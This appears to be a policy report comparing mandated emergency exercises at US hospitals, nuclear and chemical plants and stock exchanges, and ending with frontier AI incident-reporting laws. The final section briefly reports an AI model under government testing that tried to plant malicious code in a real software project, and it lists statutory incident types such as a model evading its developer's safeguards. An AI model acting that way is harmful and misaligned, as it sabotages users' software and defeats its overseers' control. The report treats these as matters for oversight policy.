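Exercises can also reveal, before a real emergency, problems that nobody would find by reading a plan. In 2010, California ran a statewide exercise simulating a series of explosions. Hunter, Yang and colleagues (2012), in *Integrating a framework for conducting public health systems research*, surveyed the organisations involved, including 121 hospitals. Most of the comments about communication concerned equipment or systems that had failed. A website for reporting hospitals' status did not work as expected, so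 staff had to fall back on radio, fax or runners.

Reviewers have interpreted the evidence cautiously. An older systematic review, summarised in *Incidence management system of the healthcare institutions for disaster management*, concluded from limited evidence that drills could be effective in training hospital staff. The drills made staff familiar with procedures and exposed problems in command, communication, triage and patient flow. These are reasonable grounds for holding exercises, but they don't establish how many lives, if any, a national requirement would save.

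### The Manchester Arena bombing

The best evidence from a real emergency comes from England. On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and 116 others needed hospital treatment. Two months earlier, health services in the city had held two exercises for an attack with many casualties. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop for 108 people, mainly commanders. Exercise Socrates ran in real time, with 187 simulated casualties from a bombing and shooting at the airport.

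Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all in Manchester, who had responded to terrorist attacks in 2017. Those who had taken part in an exercise felt significantly better prepared by their training than those who had not. But they did not rate their own performance during the response significantly higher, and similar shares of the two groups (92% and 90%) said their main role had been clear.

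That could mean the exercises increased confidence without improving performance. It could also mean the benefits spread to staff who had missed the exercises. Some of them worked alongside colleagues who had attended, and everyone worked under a casualty plan that the exercises had tested. If one trained consultant organises an emergency department well, untrained colleagues perform better too, and comparing the two groups won't show that effect.

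Skryabina and colleagues interviewed 21 responders and heard specific accounts of what the exercises had changed. The exercises tested a new plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take. The plan was still in development, but managers trusted it enough to use it after the bombing, so ambulance controllers didn't have to call hospitals to find beds. One hospital had fixed problems with its blood supply. A doctor had learned to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and was sure that this had changed decisions on the night of the bombing.

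Some interviewees believed these changes saved lives, and they may be right. But the researchers did not compare patients' outcomes, and people who found exercises useful may have been more likely to volunteer for the study. Skryabina and colleagues call their evidence "strong" and "objective", but most of it is participants' own judgements.

The format seems to have mattered. Of the 20 people who attended only the real-time exercise, 19 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with two of the five who attended only the tabletop. The numbers are very small and the tabletop was aimed at commanders, but the pattern suggests caution about relying on tabletops alone. Under the CMS rule, half of a hospital's required exercises can be tabletops.

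The training may also have helped because it was recent. Several participants said their roles were still fresh in their minds, and one doubted whether the training would have worked as well after six months. A US hospital can go a year or two between full-scale or functional exercises, long enough for staff to leave or to forget much of what they practised.

### Pandemics, cyber-attacks and evacuations

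Evidence from other kinds of emergency is thinner. *Exploring health service preparation for the COVID-19 crisis utilizing simulation-based activities* reports interviews with 11 leaders and simulation trainers at a large Norwegian hospital. They considered the hospital's strong existing culture of simulation crucial because it let the hospital expand training quickly when the pandemic arrived. Regular practice could plausibly have this benefit even when earlier scenarios had little to do with a pandemic. But the interviewees included people who ran the simulations, and the study had no comparison hospital.

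The evidence on cyber-attacks comes from one hospital exercise and one real attack, and there is no evidence that an exercise preceded the attack. *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* describes how a German university hospital rehearsed the first three days of a complete IT failure. Staff first spent eight months reviewing every process that depended on computers, creating paper alternatives where necessary and writing emergency plans for each department. Much of the benefit probably came from this preparation, which the hospital might never have done if it had not planned an exercise. Participants mostly found the exercise worthwhile, but the study did not test the paper system in a real attack.

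*When all computers shut down* examines a real cyber-attack on a general hospital and notes that hospitals' solutions to such attacks often seem to be based on intuition and little evidence. During the 2017 WannaCry attack on England's health service, admissions at infected hospitals fell by 6%. Comparing infected hospitals that had rehearsed an IT failure with those that had not would be a good test of exercises, but the WannaCry figures don't separate the two groups.

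Evacuation research has a similar gap. In *Use of simulation models when developing and testing hospital evacuation plans*, hospital staff worked through an evacuation in real time, using magnetic symbols on whiteboards to represent patients, staff and vehicles. Such a simulation can show that a plan needs more ambulances than the hospital has, but not how long nurses take to carry a patient down a dark staircase or whether patients would be safer in a real evacuation.

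### How researchers could find out

Major emergencies are rare and unpredictable, so researchers seldom get a case like Manchester, where a real attack closely followed an exercise for the same kind of attack. According to Hunter and colleagues, there are also no agreed standards for a good response, and realistic exercises cost so much that researchers tend to study discussions, or exercises with only a few participants.

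One proposal is to use large exercises as experiments. When hundreds of organisations take part in the same exercise, researchers could randomly vary the scenario or the problems that arise during it, then compare the responses. For instance, some hospitals might lose their telephones while others lose their internet connection. This would produce much better evidence about which problems slow hospitals down. But it would measure only simulated responses, so researchers would need records from later emergencies to learn whether patients benefited.

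The CMS rule makes such follow-up more feasible because it requires thousands of hospitals to hold exercises every year and keep records of them. If CMS collected the dates, formats and main findings, researchers could use them after the next hurricane or cyberattack to compare hospitals by what they had rehearsed and how recently.

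## What has the mandate cost, and who has helped providers meet it?

CMS estimated in 2016 that the rule would cost providers $373 million in its first year. Its latest estimate, from February 2026, is $401 million a year for paperwork alone, but that is probably about three times too high because of the way CMS calculated wages. Exercises account for about an eighth of the estimate. Providers get much of their outside help through local health care coalitions, which depend on a $240 million federal programme that the White House tried to abolish in 2025.

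### What CMS counted

GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2016), a review of the rule for Congress, gives CMS's original cost projections. The projected first-year total works out to roughly $5,000 for each of the more than 70,000 providers. CMS expected the total to fall to about $25 million a year after that.

| CMS estimate | What it covers | Hours | Cost |
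|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, first year | All costs | | $373 million |
| 2016, first year | Paperwork only | 3,089,505 | $280 million |
| 2016, later years | All costs | | About $25 million a year |
| 2019 | Savings from that year's changes | | $124 million a year |
| 2020 | Paperwork, without nursing homes | 1,260,474 | $123 million a year |
| 2026 | Paperwork, without nursing homes | 1,251,158 | $401 million a year |

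When CMS reduced the frequency of plan reviews, training and outpatient exercises, its *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Regulatory Provisions To Promote Program Efficiency* (2019) estimated savings of $70 million from reviews, $26 million from training, $21 million from exercises and $7 million from emergency plans. These savings look odd because they total about five times CMS's 2016 projection of the whole rule's cost in a normal year.

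This is partly because in 2016 CMS assumed most providers would review their plans every year anyway, so it counted no cost for the review. It changed its mind after hearing from providers, then claimed a saving for halving the work. But the other savings still come to $54 million, more than twice the original $25 million. Either the 2016 projection was much too low or the 2019 savings were too high. CMS warned that the savings could be "substantially higher or lower" than it estimated.

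### Why the 2026 figure is probably too high

Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office for the paperwork they impose. CMS let its approval for this rule lapse in January 2023 and applied to reinstate it in February 2026, though providers' duties continued throughout. The application, CMS's *Emergency Preparedness Requirements for Medicare and Medicaid Participating Providers and Suppliers* (2026), gives two totals for the yearly hours of paperwork, 1,215,158 on the summary form and 1,251,158 in the supporting statement. The second is almost certainly right, because the individual items add up to within one hour of it. Someone seems to have swapped two digits on the form, so it overstates the fall in hours since 2020 as 45,316 instead of 9,316.

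The cost is a bigger problem. Dividing $401 million by the hours gives about $321 an hour, far more than any of the staff involved would earn. In the supporting statement, CMS assumes that an administrator ($129 an hour, including overheads), a nurse ($91) and a facilities manager ($101) share most of the work. The $321 that CMS calls a "blended" hourly cost is the sum of these three rates, and their average is $107.

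The sum would be correct if all three people worked every hour together, but then the total should be about 3.7 million staff hours, not 1.25 million. More likely, CMS took hours of individual staff time from its earlier rules and multiplied them by the hourly cost of three people. The 2020 filing implied about $97 an hour, and wages did not triple in between. For agreements between organ procurement organisations and transplant hospitals, CMS costed each person's time separately, as one would expect.

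At the average rate, the yearly cost would be about $134 million, close to the $123 million in the 2020 filing. CMS gives other reasons for the increase, including higher wages and a standard set of staff for every kind of provider. It acknowledges that the standard set could overstate the cost for some facilities and understate it for others, such as hospitals.

Neither figure includes nursing homes, because a 1987 law exempts nursing home regulations from the Paperwork Reduction Act. The omission is large, since there are about 15,000 nursing homes and their reviews and training are more frequent. CMS also lists their exclusion among the reasons the hours fell after 2020, which is puzzling because CMS (2020) had already left them out.

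### What exercises cost one hospital

CMS's tables make it possible to separate exercises from the rule's other duties. The figures below are yearly averages for an existing hospital without Joint Commission accreditation.

| Duty | Hours | Cost at $321 an hour | Cost at $107 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the emergency plan | 22 | $7,062 | $2,354 |
| Training staff | 20 | $6,420 | $2,140 |
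| Exercises | 9 | $2,889 | $963 |
| Total | 51 | $16,371 | $5,457 |

The nine hours cover two exercises, so CMS allows four and a half hours for each. In that time, staff have to write a scenario, run the exercise, analyse the response and file the record. That might be enough for a simple tabletop exercise, but it would be very tight for anything larger.

The nine hours also don't cover everyone who takes part. If six people at the small hospital from the tornado example each spend two hours on their October tabletop, they already use 12 hours of staff time. If 40 nurses then spend four hours each on the county's full-scale exercise in May, their time alone costs $14,560 at CMS's rate, about 15 times the $963. A paperwork estimate isn't meant to capture the full cost of an exercise, so CMS hasn't necessarily made a mistake. But either $963 or $2,889 would be far too low an estimate of what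 two hospital exercises cost.

Of the 4,417 hospitals in the filing, 3,296 are accredited by the Joint Commission. CMS attributes none of their exercise costs to the rule because it assumes they would hold the exercises anyway to keep their accreditation.

The government's own costs are small. CMS estimates them at $14.2 million a year, which includes one hour of a state reviewer's time, at $64, to check each existing provider's exercises. An hour is enough to confirm that the records exist, but it leaves little time to judge whether the exercises were any good.

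### The case for a rule with no measured benefit

GAO reports that CMS described the rule's benefits only qualitatively. CMS expected the rule to help keep people safe by making providers plan for disasters, but did not estimate how many deaths or injuries it would prevent.

Instead, CMS (2016) argued from the weaknesses it saw in existing requirements. Without a plan, a facility might struggle to keep caring for its patients, and untrained staff might struggle to carry one out. CMS was also encouraged by the mostly favourable public comments. These are reasons to expect a benefit, but they don't show how large it would be or whether this rule would achieve it.

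A rough calculation suggests why CMS might have thought the rule worthwhile anyway. CMS estimated that it would cost an average of about $100 million a year from 2016 to 2020. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, close to the values US agencies used at the time, the rule would justify its cost by preventing about ten deaths a year across more than 70,000 providers. Twelve residents died at a single Florida nursing home after Hurricane Irma. Ten deaths a year is a small number for so many providers, but nobody has yet shown that the rule prevents that many.

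### Providers' objections and CMS's replies

Commenters on the 2013 proposal objected that it would be hard to take on new duties without extra payment from Medicare, Medicaid or the Hospital Preparedness Program, the federal grant programme that supports health care coalitions. Some said their regions were already losing funding from that programme.

Others asked for technical help, because busy facilities would struggle to find what they needed in a long list of federal resources. CMS promised guidance, encouraged facilities to share the work with their neighbours, and referred them to ASPR TRACIE, but it did not plan to provide formal assistance such as its own training sessions. ASPR TRACIE did not focus on the rule's requirements at first, but it and CMS have since worked together for a decade to support the providers the rule covers.

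Hospitals also complained of duplication. The American Hospital Association (2014) told CMS that hospitals already planned and drilled for disasters regularly, and urged it to align the rule with existing standards. Many commenters who raised this point wanted CMS to rely on the Joint Commission's standards, and some noted that CMS had cited a 2007–2008 edition of the commission's manual. CMS replied that it had used those standards only as a reference, that it had the authority to set its own conditions, and that facilities that exceeded those conditions would still comply.

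In that reply, CMS established its authority but didn't explain what accredited hospitals would gain from a second set of requirements. CMS's own cost estimates partly support the hospitals, since CMS assumes accredited hospitals already ran exercises. The case for the rule is stronger for hospitals and other providers without such accreditation.

One commenter wanted small hospitals with limited capabilities to be able to develop their plans with local emergency networks. CMS agreed and encouraged them to join coalitions, though other commenters pointed out that some regions had none. CMS also concluded that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small rural hospitals, but there is some reason to doubt this. In its 2026 figures, CMS allows eight hours a year for exercises at an unaccredited critical access hospital and nine at other unaccredited hospitals, so the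 smaller hospital has nearly the same work and far fewer people to do it. Many outpatient providers had less experience of emergency planning, as the Congressional Research Service noted in 2017, so they may have had an even harder time.

CMS rejected at least one proposal because it thought the requirement would burden providers excessively. A commenter had suggested that facilities send their emergency plans, including their arrangements for sheltering and evacuation, to the local emergency management agency for review. Such a review might have caught the shared warehouse in the Hurricane Ida disaster.

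By 2025 the rule was drawing far fewer comments. CMS received nearly 400 on its 2013 proposal but only five when it announced that it would renew the paperwork approval, perhaps because a renewal doesn't change anyone's duties. Provider groups again objected to the burden and to overlap with state and local rules, while individuals supported the requirements. CMS answered that providers could satisfy the federal rule by meeting state or local requirements that were at least as strict. A hospital that holds a suitable exercise for its state therefore doesn't need to repeat it for CMS.

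Some health professionals want CMS to be firmer. APIC (2026), an association of 15,000 infection prevention specialists, called the work a "necessary and appropriate burden" and urged full enforcement. It also described yearly reviews as essential, although since 2019 CMS has required them only of nursing homes.

### How coalitions share the work

A health care coalition brings together hospitals, public health departments, ambulance services, emergency managers and other organisations in an area. The federal government piloted coalitions in 2007 and has funded them nationwide since 2012 through the Hospital Preparedness Program. State and territorial health departments receive and administer the money.

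Sharing makes the biggest difference for full-scale exercises. Suppose it takes 200 hours to plan one, including writing the scenario, recruiting mock patients and persuading the ambulance service to release a crew. A small hospital working alone would have to do all of this. In a coalition of 20 providers that split the work evenly, each would contribute ten hours, and the ambulance crew would turn up once instead of 20 times. Each provider would still pay its own staff to take part and write its own analysis.

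Coalitions can also help in a real emergency. E&E News' *Hospitals use this program to evacuate in disasters* describes how a federally funded coordinator in New Mexico helped evacuate a hospital during a wildfire in Ruidoso. High winds had ruled out aircraft, and one of the two roads out of town led through the evacuation zone. The coordinator found drivers by calling on people across the state.

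*Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19* (Barnett, Knieser and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 coalitions had more than 31,000 members, including 85% of hospitals but only 27% of ambulance agencies. Ambulance agencies are among the partners a hospital most needs in a full-scale exercise.

It is unclear whether the CMS rule caused coalition membership to grow, because Barnett and colleagues give no figure from before 2017 for comparison. The rule did give providers a good reason to join, since a coalition can supply the community exercise they need. PA Times' *Revisions to CMS Emergency Preparedness Rule Could Hinder Developing Collaboration* argued that CMS should have collected more data on how the rule affected such relationships before relaxing it. Membership is also an imperfect measure, because it counts a hospital that joins a mailing list the same as one that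 helps run the annual exercise.

### A disappointing record in COVID-19

Barnett and colleagues list failures during the pandemic in managing surges of patients, distributing protective equipment, sharing information and getting health care organisations to work together, all of which coalitions exist to prevent. They conclude that the coalitions' effectiveness nationally remains uncertain. Their article is a commentary and does not compare areas with strong and weak coalitions, so it can't show how much worse the response would have been without coalitions.

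They do offer a plausible account of what went wrong. Health departments run the grants but can't make hospitals take part meaningfully, and they have had less and less money to persuade them. Hospitals often serve patients across county and state lines, but the funding is divided along those lines. Some coalitions could manage an emergency response, but many saw themselves mainly as planning groups or support networks.

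Barnett and colleagues suggest adjusting Medicare payments to reward health systems that contribute to coalitions. The federal agency in charge of the programme, now called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), had already looked into linking coalition participation to accreditation or payment but had not done so by 2020. The CMS rule requires hospitals to seek a community exercise but not to join a coalition.

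### Federal funding in 2026

Annual funding for the Hospital Preparedness Program fell from $515 million in 2003 to $275.5 million in 2020. In May 2025 President Trump proposed eliminating it in the 2026 budget, as Infection Control Today's *The Chopping Block* (2025) reports. Republican-led and Democratic-led states objected that they could not easily replace the money, according to Healthbeat's *White House calls this 911 era fund wasteful* (2025). A spokesperson for the Texas health department called the programme the main source of government funding for disaster preparedness in the health care system.

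The programme survived, and after the 2026 health appropriations became law in February, ASPR (2026) budgeted $240 million for its grants, the same as the year before. The money covers July 2026 to June 2027 and is less than half the 2003 amount, even before adjusting for inflation. In *Hospital Preparedness Program / Health Care Readiness and Recovery (HCRR)* (2026), Trust for America's Health asks Congress for $500 million for 2027, though for a wider group of programmes that includes these grants.

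Losing this money wouldn't change hospitals' legal duties, but it might make their exercises worse. If a coalition closed and nobody else in the area ran a full-scale exercise, its hospitals could switch to functional exercises inside their own buildings. They would still comply with the CMS rule but would no longer practise with the ambulance crews and neighbouring hospitals they would need in a disaster.

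## How do other US regulators make private companies exercise?

Some US regulators do much more than check documents. At nuclear power plants, federal inspectors watch an emergency exercise every two years, note what went wrong, and then check whether the company finds the same faults. Chemical plants must report on their tabletop and field exercises within 90 days, but no outsider has to watch. Stock exchanges must test their backup systems every year with the members they most depend on. Evidence that watched exercises uncover more faults than unwatched ones is hard to find. In April 2026, the nuclear regulator decided to stop running one kind of exercise itself.

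### Who exercises at a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's commercial reactors. Its regulations, quoted in NRC (2005), require each company to exercise its emergency plan at each site every two years. The exercise must test procedures, equipment, communications and the public warning system. A company with three sites therefore needs three exercises every two years, whereas CMS has not made clear whether one exercise can count for a whole hospital system.

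FEMA regulations also require local governments within about ten miles of a nuclear plant to join the company and the state in a full exercise at least every two years. States within 50 miles must also rehearse, at least every five years, how they would keep people from consuming contaminated food and water. FEMA evaluates how state and local agencies perform, while the NRC evaluates the company.

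The NRC used to require an exercise every year. A petitioner complained that it took a lot of resources and was of marginal importance to safety, and the agency then gave companies more freedom over their training between exercises held every two years (NRC, *Production and Utilization Facilities; Emergency Planning and Preparedness Exercise Requirements*, 1996).

### How inspectors grade the exercise

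Inspectors have followed the NRC's current procedure, *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), since 1 July 2026. It budgets 80 to 85 hours for each exercise, while CMS allows one hour of a state reviewer's time to check a provider's exercises.

Inspectors concentrate on four tasks: classifying how serious the emergency is, notifying the authorities, estimating radiation doses, and recommending how to protect the public. Some tasks have a clear standard. For example, the company must notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. The company scores its own staff on classification, notification and recommendations, and inspectors check the scores.

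The inspectors then keep their findings secret until the company has finished its own critique and presented the conclusions to senior managers. They can sit in on the company's discussions but may not reveal a weakness they saw, even if the company seems to be reaching the same conclusion.

Suppose operators at a nuclear plant rank a simulated leak one level too low on the emergency scale. An inspector notices but says nothing until the company has critiqued its own performance. If the critique catches the mistake, the company can correct it, and inspectors will look for it again at the next exercise. If the critique misses it, the inspector raises it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers whether the omission is itself a failure. Managers don't know what the inspectors saw, so they have a good reason to report every mistake they find. A hospital has no such reason under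 the CMS rule, because nobody has an independent account to compare with its analysis.

Admitting a problem does not always excuse the company. If a notification is late because nobody updated the telephone list, the NRC treats the delay as a failure to comply, since the company could have prevented it. The NRC can also find a failure to comply if the people running the exercise hide a weakness by prompting the participants.

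Inspectors also check whether old weaknesses have returned. One repeat or one success is not enough to show whether the company's corrections worked, since a success may come from a single well-drilled team. If the NRC had inspected the hospital in the ventilator example, its inspectors would have timed the eleven-minute delay themselves. At the next exercise, they would have checked whether someone had moved the batteries and whether a different shift could find them.

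Inspectors review the scenario beforehand, so a company can't simply choose an easy one. During the exercise, inspectors must not leave scenario papers lying around or hover where staff are about to face a decision. However, nobody can operate real reactor components for an exercise, and repair teams have to simulate part of their work.

### When a company has to repeat an exercise

The NRC can require a "remedial" exercise if participants knew too much about the scenario, for instance because the company had recently practiced much of it with the same staff. It can also require one if the scenario gave staff no chance to show key skills, if the company ran the exercise in a way that took that chance away, or if staff performed so poorly that the NRC cannot tell whether they still have those skills. The first three grounds stop a company from passing with an exercise that tested very little,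 which is easy to do under the CMS rule.

State and local agencies may also have to repeat an exercise. Under the federal definition reproduced by Lexaris, a remedial exercise covers deficiencies in an earlier joint exercise that are significant enough to affect public health and safety. If problems persist, FEMA can withdraw its approval of the area's emergency plans. A memorandum between FEMA and the NRC in the Code of Federal Regulations links such withdrawals to NRC enforcement, so a company can face consequences for weaknesses in plans it doesn't control.

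In practice, remedial exercises are rare. NRC's *Attachment 82001.06*, an older guide for inspectors, says that a company in difficulty more often "invites" the agency to watch a drill the company had already scheduled. Remedial exercises may be rare because companies prepare well, or because the NRC prefers to fix problems informally rather than record a formal failure.

The public may not learn of a failure straight away. FEMA holds a public meeting after the exercise, where an NRC representative comments on how it went. If the exercise was successful, the representative can announce that it demonstrated "reasonable assurance" that the company could protect the public. If it was unsuccessful, or if inspectors haven't decided yet, the NRC suggests saying only that inspectors were "unable to conclude" their review. The NRC's official inspection report comes later.

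### Changes at nuclear plants in 2026

In 2026, the NRC cut resources for safety inspections by about 38% and for security inspections by 50%, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Inspectors still watch the emergency exercise held every two years, but the agency is giving up its leading role in security exercises.

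In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) "force-on-force" exercises, a mock attacking force tries to defeat a nuclear plant's guards, using laser equipment instead of live weapons. The NRC has run them since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Each operating reactor faces one every three years. The commissioners decided in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) that companies will run the exercises after the current three-year cycle, and the NRC will observe. NRC staff must present a transition plan by June 2028.

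Two other changes apply sooner. Companies get a larger role in writing scenarios, although the NRC must still approve them. The agency will also describe results in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses. Its staff had proposed dropping the existing terms for outcomes, and estimated that their proposals would cut inspection from 287 hours a year to 149–170, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*.

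The NRC (2026) mainly argues that the new process makes better use of companies' resources and lets plants fit the exercises into their normal security work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that the agency is phasing out independent tests that Congress required after the attacks of September 2001.

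The commissioners told staff to adjust oversight promptly if companies' performance declines significantly, but a decline will be harder to spot if companies run the exercises, help write the scenarios and no longer receive a clear verdict. Congress will still get some information, because the law requires a yearly report on the results of security exercises, which the NRC produces in classified and unclassified versions.

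In July 2026, NRC (2026) proposed to let every type of reactor use "performance-based" emergency planning, with planning zones tailored to each plant. With smaller zones, fewer local governments might have to join the exercises.

### Chemical plants: a better report, but no audience

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires exercises at facilities that hold large amounts of listed toxic or flammable chemicals, unless they have only the lowest-risk processes. These facilities must hold a notification exercise every year. Those that would respond to an accident with their own staff and equipment, rather than rely on the local fire department, must also hold tabletop and field exercises.

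The notification exercise is little more than a round of telephone calls. In the example in EPA's *Risk Management Program Emergency Response Exercises* (2026), an employee calls every contact in the emergency plan, says at the start and end of each call that it is an exercise, and records who answered and when. The plant then corrects any wrong numbers. This would catch the kind of out-of-date telephone list that can put a nuclear company in breach.

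The larger exercises are infrequent. Plants with their own response teams must hold a tabletop before 21 December 2026 and then at least every three years. They must also hold a field exercise, in which people and equipment deploy, before 15 March 2027 and then at least every ten years. Local emergency agencies can agree in writing to a longer gap. Over ten years, such a plant might hold one field exercise and three or four tabletops, while a hospital would normally hold 20 exercises, ten of them full-scale or functional.

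EPA has stricter requirements than CMS for what happens after an exercise. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a plant must write a report within 90 days of each tabletop or field exercise. The report must describe the scenario, name everyone who took part, evaluate the results, recommend improvements and include a schedule for resolving the recommendations. If a real accident takes the place of an exercise, the plant must write a comparable report.

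But EPA sets no pass mark and doesn't require anyone from outside the plant to attend. The plant must invite local emergency officials, but they can decline. A plant fails mainly by not holding the exercise or not writing the report. The Code of Federal Regulations section *Emergency response program and exercises* requires the plant to include the dates of its latest exercises in the risk management plan it submits to EPA, but not the results.

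Plants can have difficulty finding local officials to exercise with. In a 2023 survey that EPA cites, 2,554 local emergency planning committees were active and about 1,236, roughly a third, were inactive or of unknown status. EPA has encouraged plants to document their unsuccessful attempts to involve local officials but doesn't require it, whereas surveyors ask hospitals for that kind of record.

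EPA has changed the exercise rules repeatedly since adding them in 2017. In 2019 it removed the minimum frequency for field exercises and made the contents of the report optional, then reversed both changes in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed a deregulatory package that would repeal many of the other 2024 requirements but keep the exercises, and asked whether plants should have to document their efforts to involve local officials. The Office of Management and Budget's rulemaking agenda lists the package as still at the proposal stage, with savings of about $235 million a year or more.

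### Stock exchanges: making the members turn up

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the computer systems of exchanges, clearing agencies and some other market institutions through Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity). Each institution must have a plan for moving to backup systems in a disaster. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the plan must be reasonably designed to restore critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption and resume trading by the next business day.

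A backup system is of little use if the main trading firms can't connect to it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *SCI entity business continuity and disaster recovery plans testing requirements* therefore requires each institution to identify the minimum group of members it would need to maintain a fair and orderly market, and to make them take part in a test at least every 12 months. Institutions must also coordinate their tests across the industry. FINRA, the private body that oversees brokers, notifies firms each April if they meet its criteria for taking part, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Consolidates Criteria for Participation in BC/DR Testing*. SIFMA's *RegSCI PlayBook* (2023), a guide from the industry's trade association, helps firms prepare for the annual test.

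This solves the partner problem better than the chemical or hospital rule does. An exchange can require a broker to take part because the broker needs access to the exchange, whereas a chemical plant has no such power over a fire department. The test also produces fairly objective results, because members can see whether they can connect and whether their orders go through. But it mainly shows whether computers and connections work on a date everyone knows in advance, and it reveals much less about how managers would decide what to do in a confusing emergency.

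The testing rule doesn't require SEC staff to observe the tests or institutions to report the results, and it doesn't define a failed test. Other parts of Regulation SCI partly make up for this. Institutions must review their systems every year, start correcting certain system problems when they discover them, and notify the SEC of some of those problems, according to the SEC's *Reg. SCI and Form SCI Supporting Statement 2024* (2024).

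In 2023 the SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI to more kinds of institution. Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* lists this proposal among those the SEC withdrew on 12 June 2025. Tang and Schmieder (2025) point out in *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules* that the SEC gave no reason. The existing testing duty was still in force in August 2026.

### Do watched exercises find more?

An inspector who watches an exercise can notice things that a company overlooks or prefers not to record. That is a good reason to have inspectors observe, but it doesn't show how much observation helps. The NRC's commissioners cited no comparison of agency-run and company-run exercises when they decided to hand the security exercises over to companies. The closest evidence in health care comes from repeat surveys of accredited hospitals, which compared two inspections rather than two ways of checking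 an exercise.

The NRC's emergency exercises could provide better evidence. Inspectors identify weaknesses before they hear the company's final conclusions, so researchers could compare the two sets of findings across many plants and count the weaknesses that companies missed. The count would probably understate the problem at companies without outside observers, because nuclear managers know that an inspector may have seen the same mistake. Researchers will also be able to compare security exercise results before and after companies start running those exercises themselves. But the NRC is also changing the scenarios and how it describes outcomes, so it would be hard to tell which change caused any difference in results.

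The table compares the main emergency or recovery exercises under each rule, leaving out the nuclear security exercises.

| | Nuclear plants | Chemical plants with their own response teams | Stock exchanges | Hospitals under the CMS rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every two years at each site | Notification every year, tabletop every three years, field exercise every ten | At least every 12 months | Two a year |
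| Observation | NRC watches the company, and FEMA evaluates state and local agencies | No outsider has to watch | Key members take part, but SEC staff need not watch | No outsider has to watch, and inspectors check records later |
| Grading | NRC judges key skills and the company's critique, and can require a repeat | The plant evaluates itself, with no pass mark | No pass mark for the test, but recovery targets for the plan | The hospital analyses its own response, with no pass mark |
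| Publication | Public meeting, then an official inspection report | Dates go to EPA, with no duty to publish results | No duty to publish results | No duty to publish results |

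## What must frontier AI companies already rehearse or report?

Frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union require companies to publish safety frameworks, assess their models and report serious incidents, but none requires an emergency exercise. Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have at times promised to hold exercises voluntarily. The most detailed public evidence of how the industry handles an emergency comes from a real one in July 2026, when an AI model that the British government was testing tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. The reviews that followed were more thorough than anything CMS requires of a hospital.

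### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

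SB 53 requires the framework to outline how the company would respond to incidents, and the company must review it every year, as Brookings explains. The law comes no closer than that to requiring exercises. CMS also requires a plan, but it makes hospitals test theirs twice a year. Under SB 53, an AI company could publish a list of emergency contacts without ever checking whether they can be reached at night.

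A large developer could bind itself to hold yearly exercises by promising them in its framework, because California can fine large developers that break their own frameworks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* notes that developers also must not lie about whether they comply with their frameworks. However, the risk of a fine gives a company a reason to leave the promise out.

SB 53 is more specific about incidents. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, companies must report four kinds:

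- tampering with a model that causes serious harm
- a catastrophic risk that comes true
- loss of control of a model that leads to injury or major property damage
- a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards

The company has 15 days from discovery to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The report can be short. Under the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, it must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The small hospital in the ventilator example could satisfy a similar rule by reporting that staff took eleven minutes to connect the batteries. It wouldn't have to mention the locked cupboard or promise to move the batteries.

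Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries could warn officials about a danger before anything goes wrong. But assessing what might happen doesn't show whether staff could cope with it.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports to contain the same information as in California. Lawmakers softened the Act with a 2026 amendment, which adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York will also have an oversight office for large developers within its Department of Financial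 Services, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports.

Illinois has also passed a law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks found, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

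The details are in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

Signatories to the code must send a first report within two days if a model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They then send updates until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They should also analyse the root cause and explain what they have done about it.

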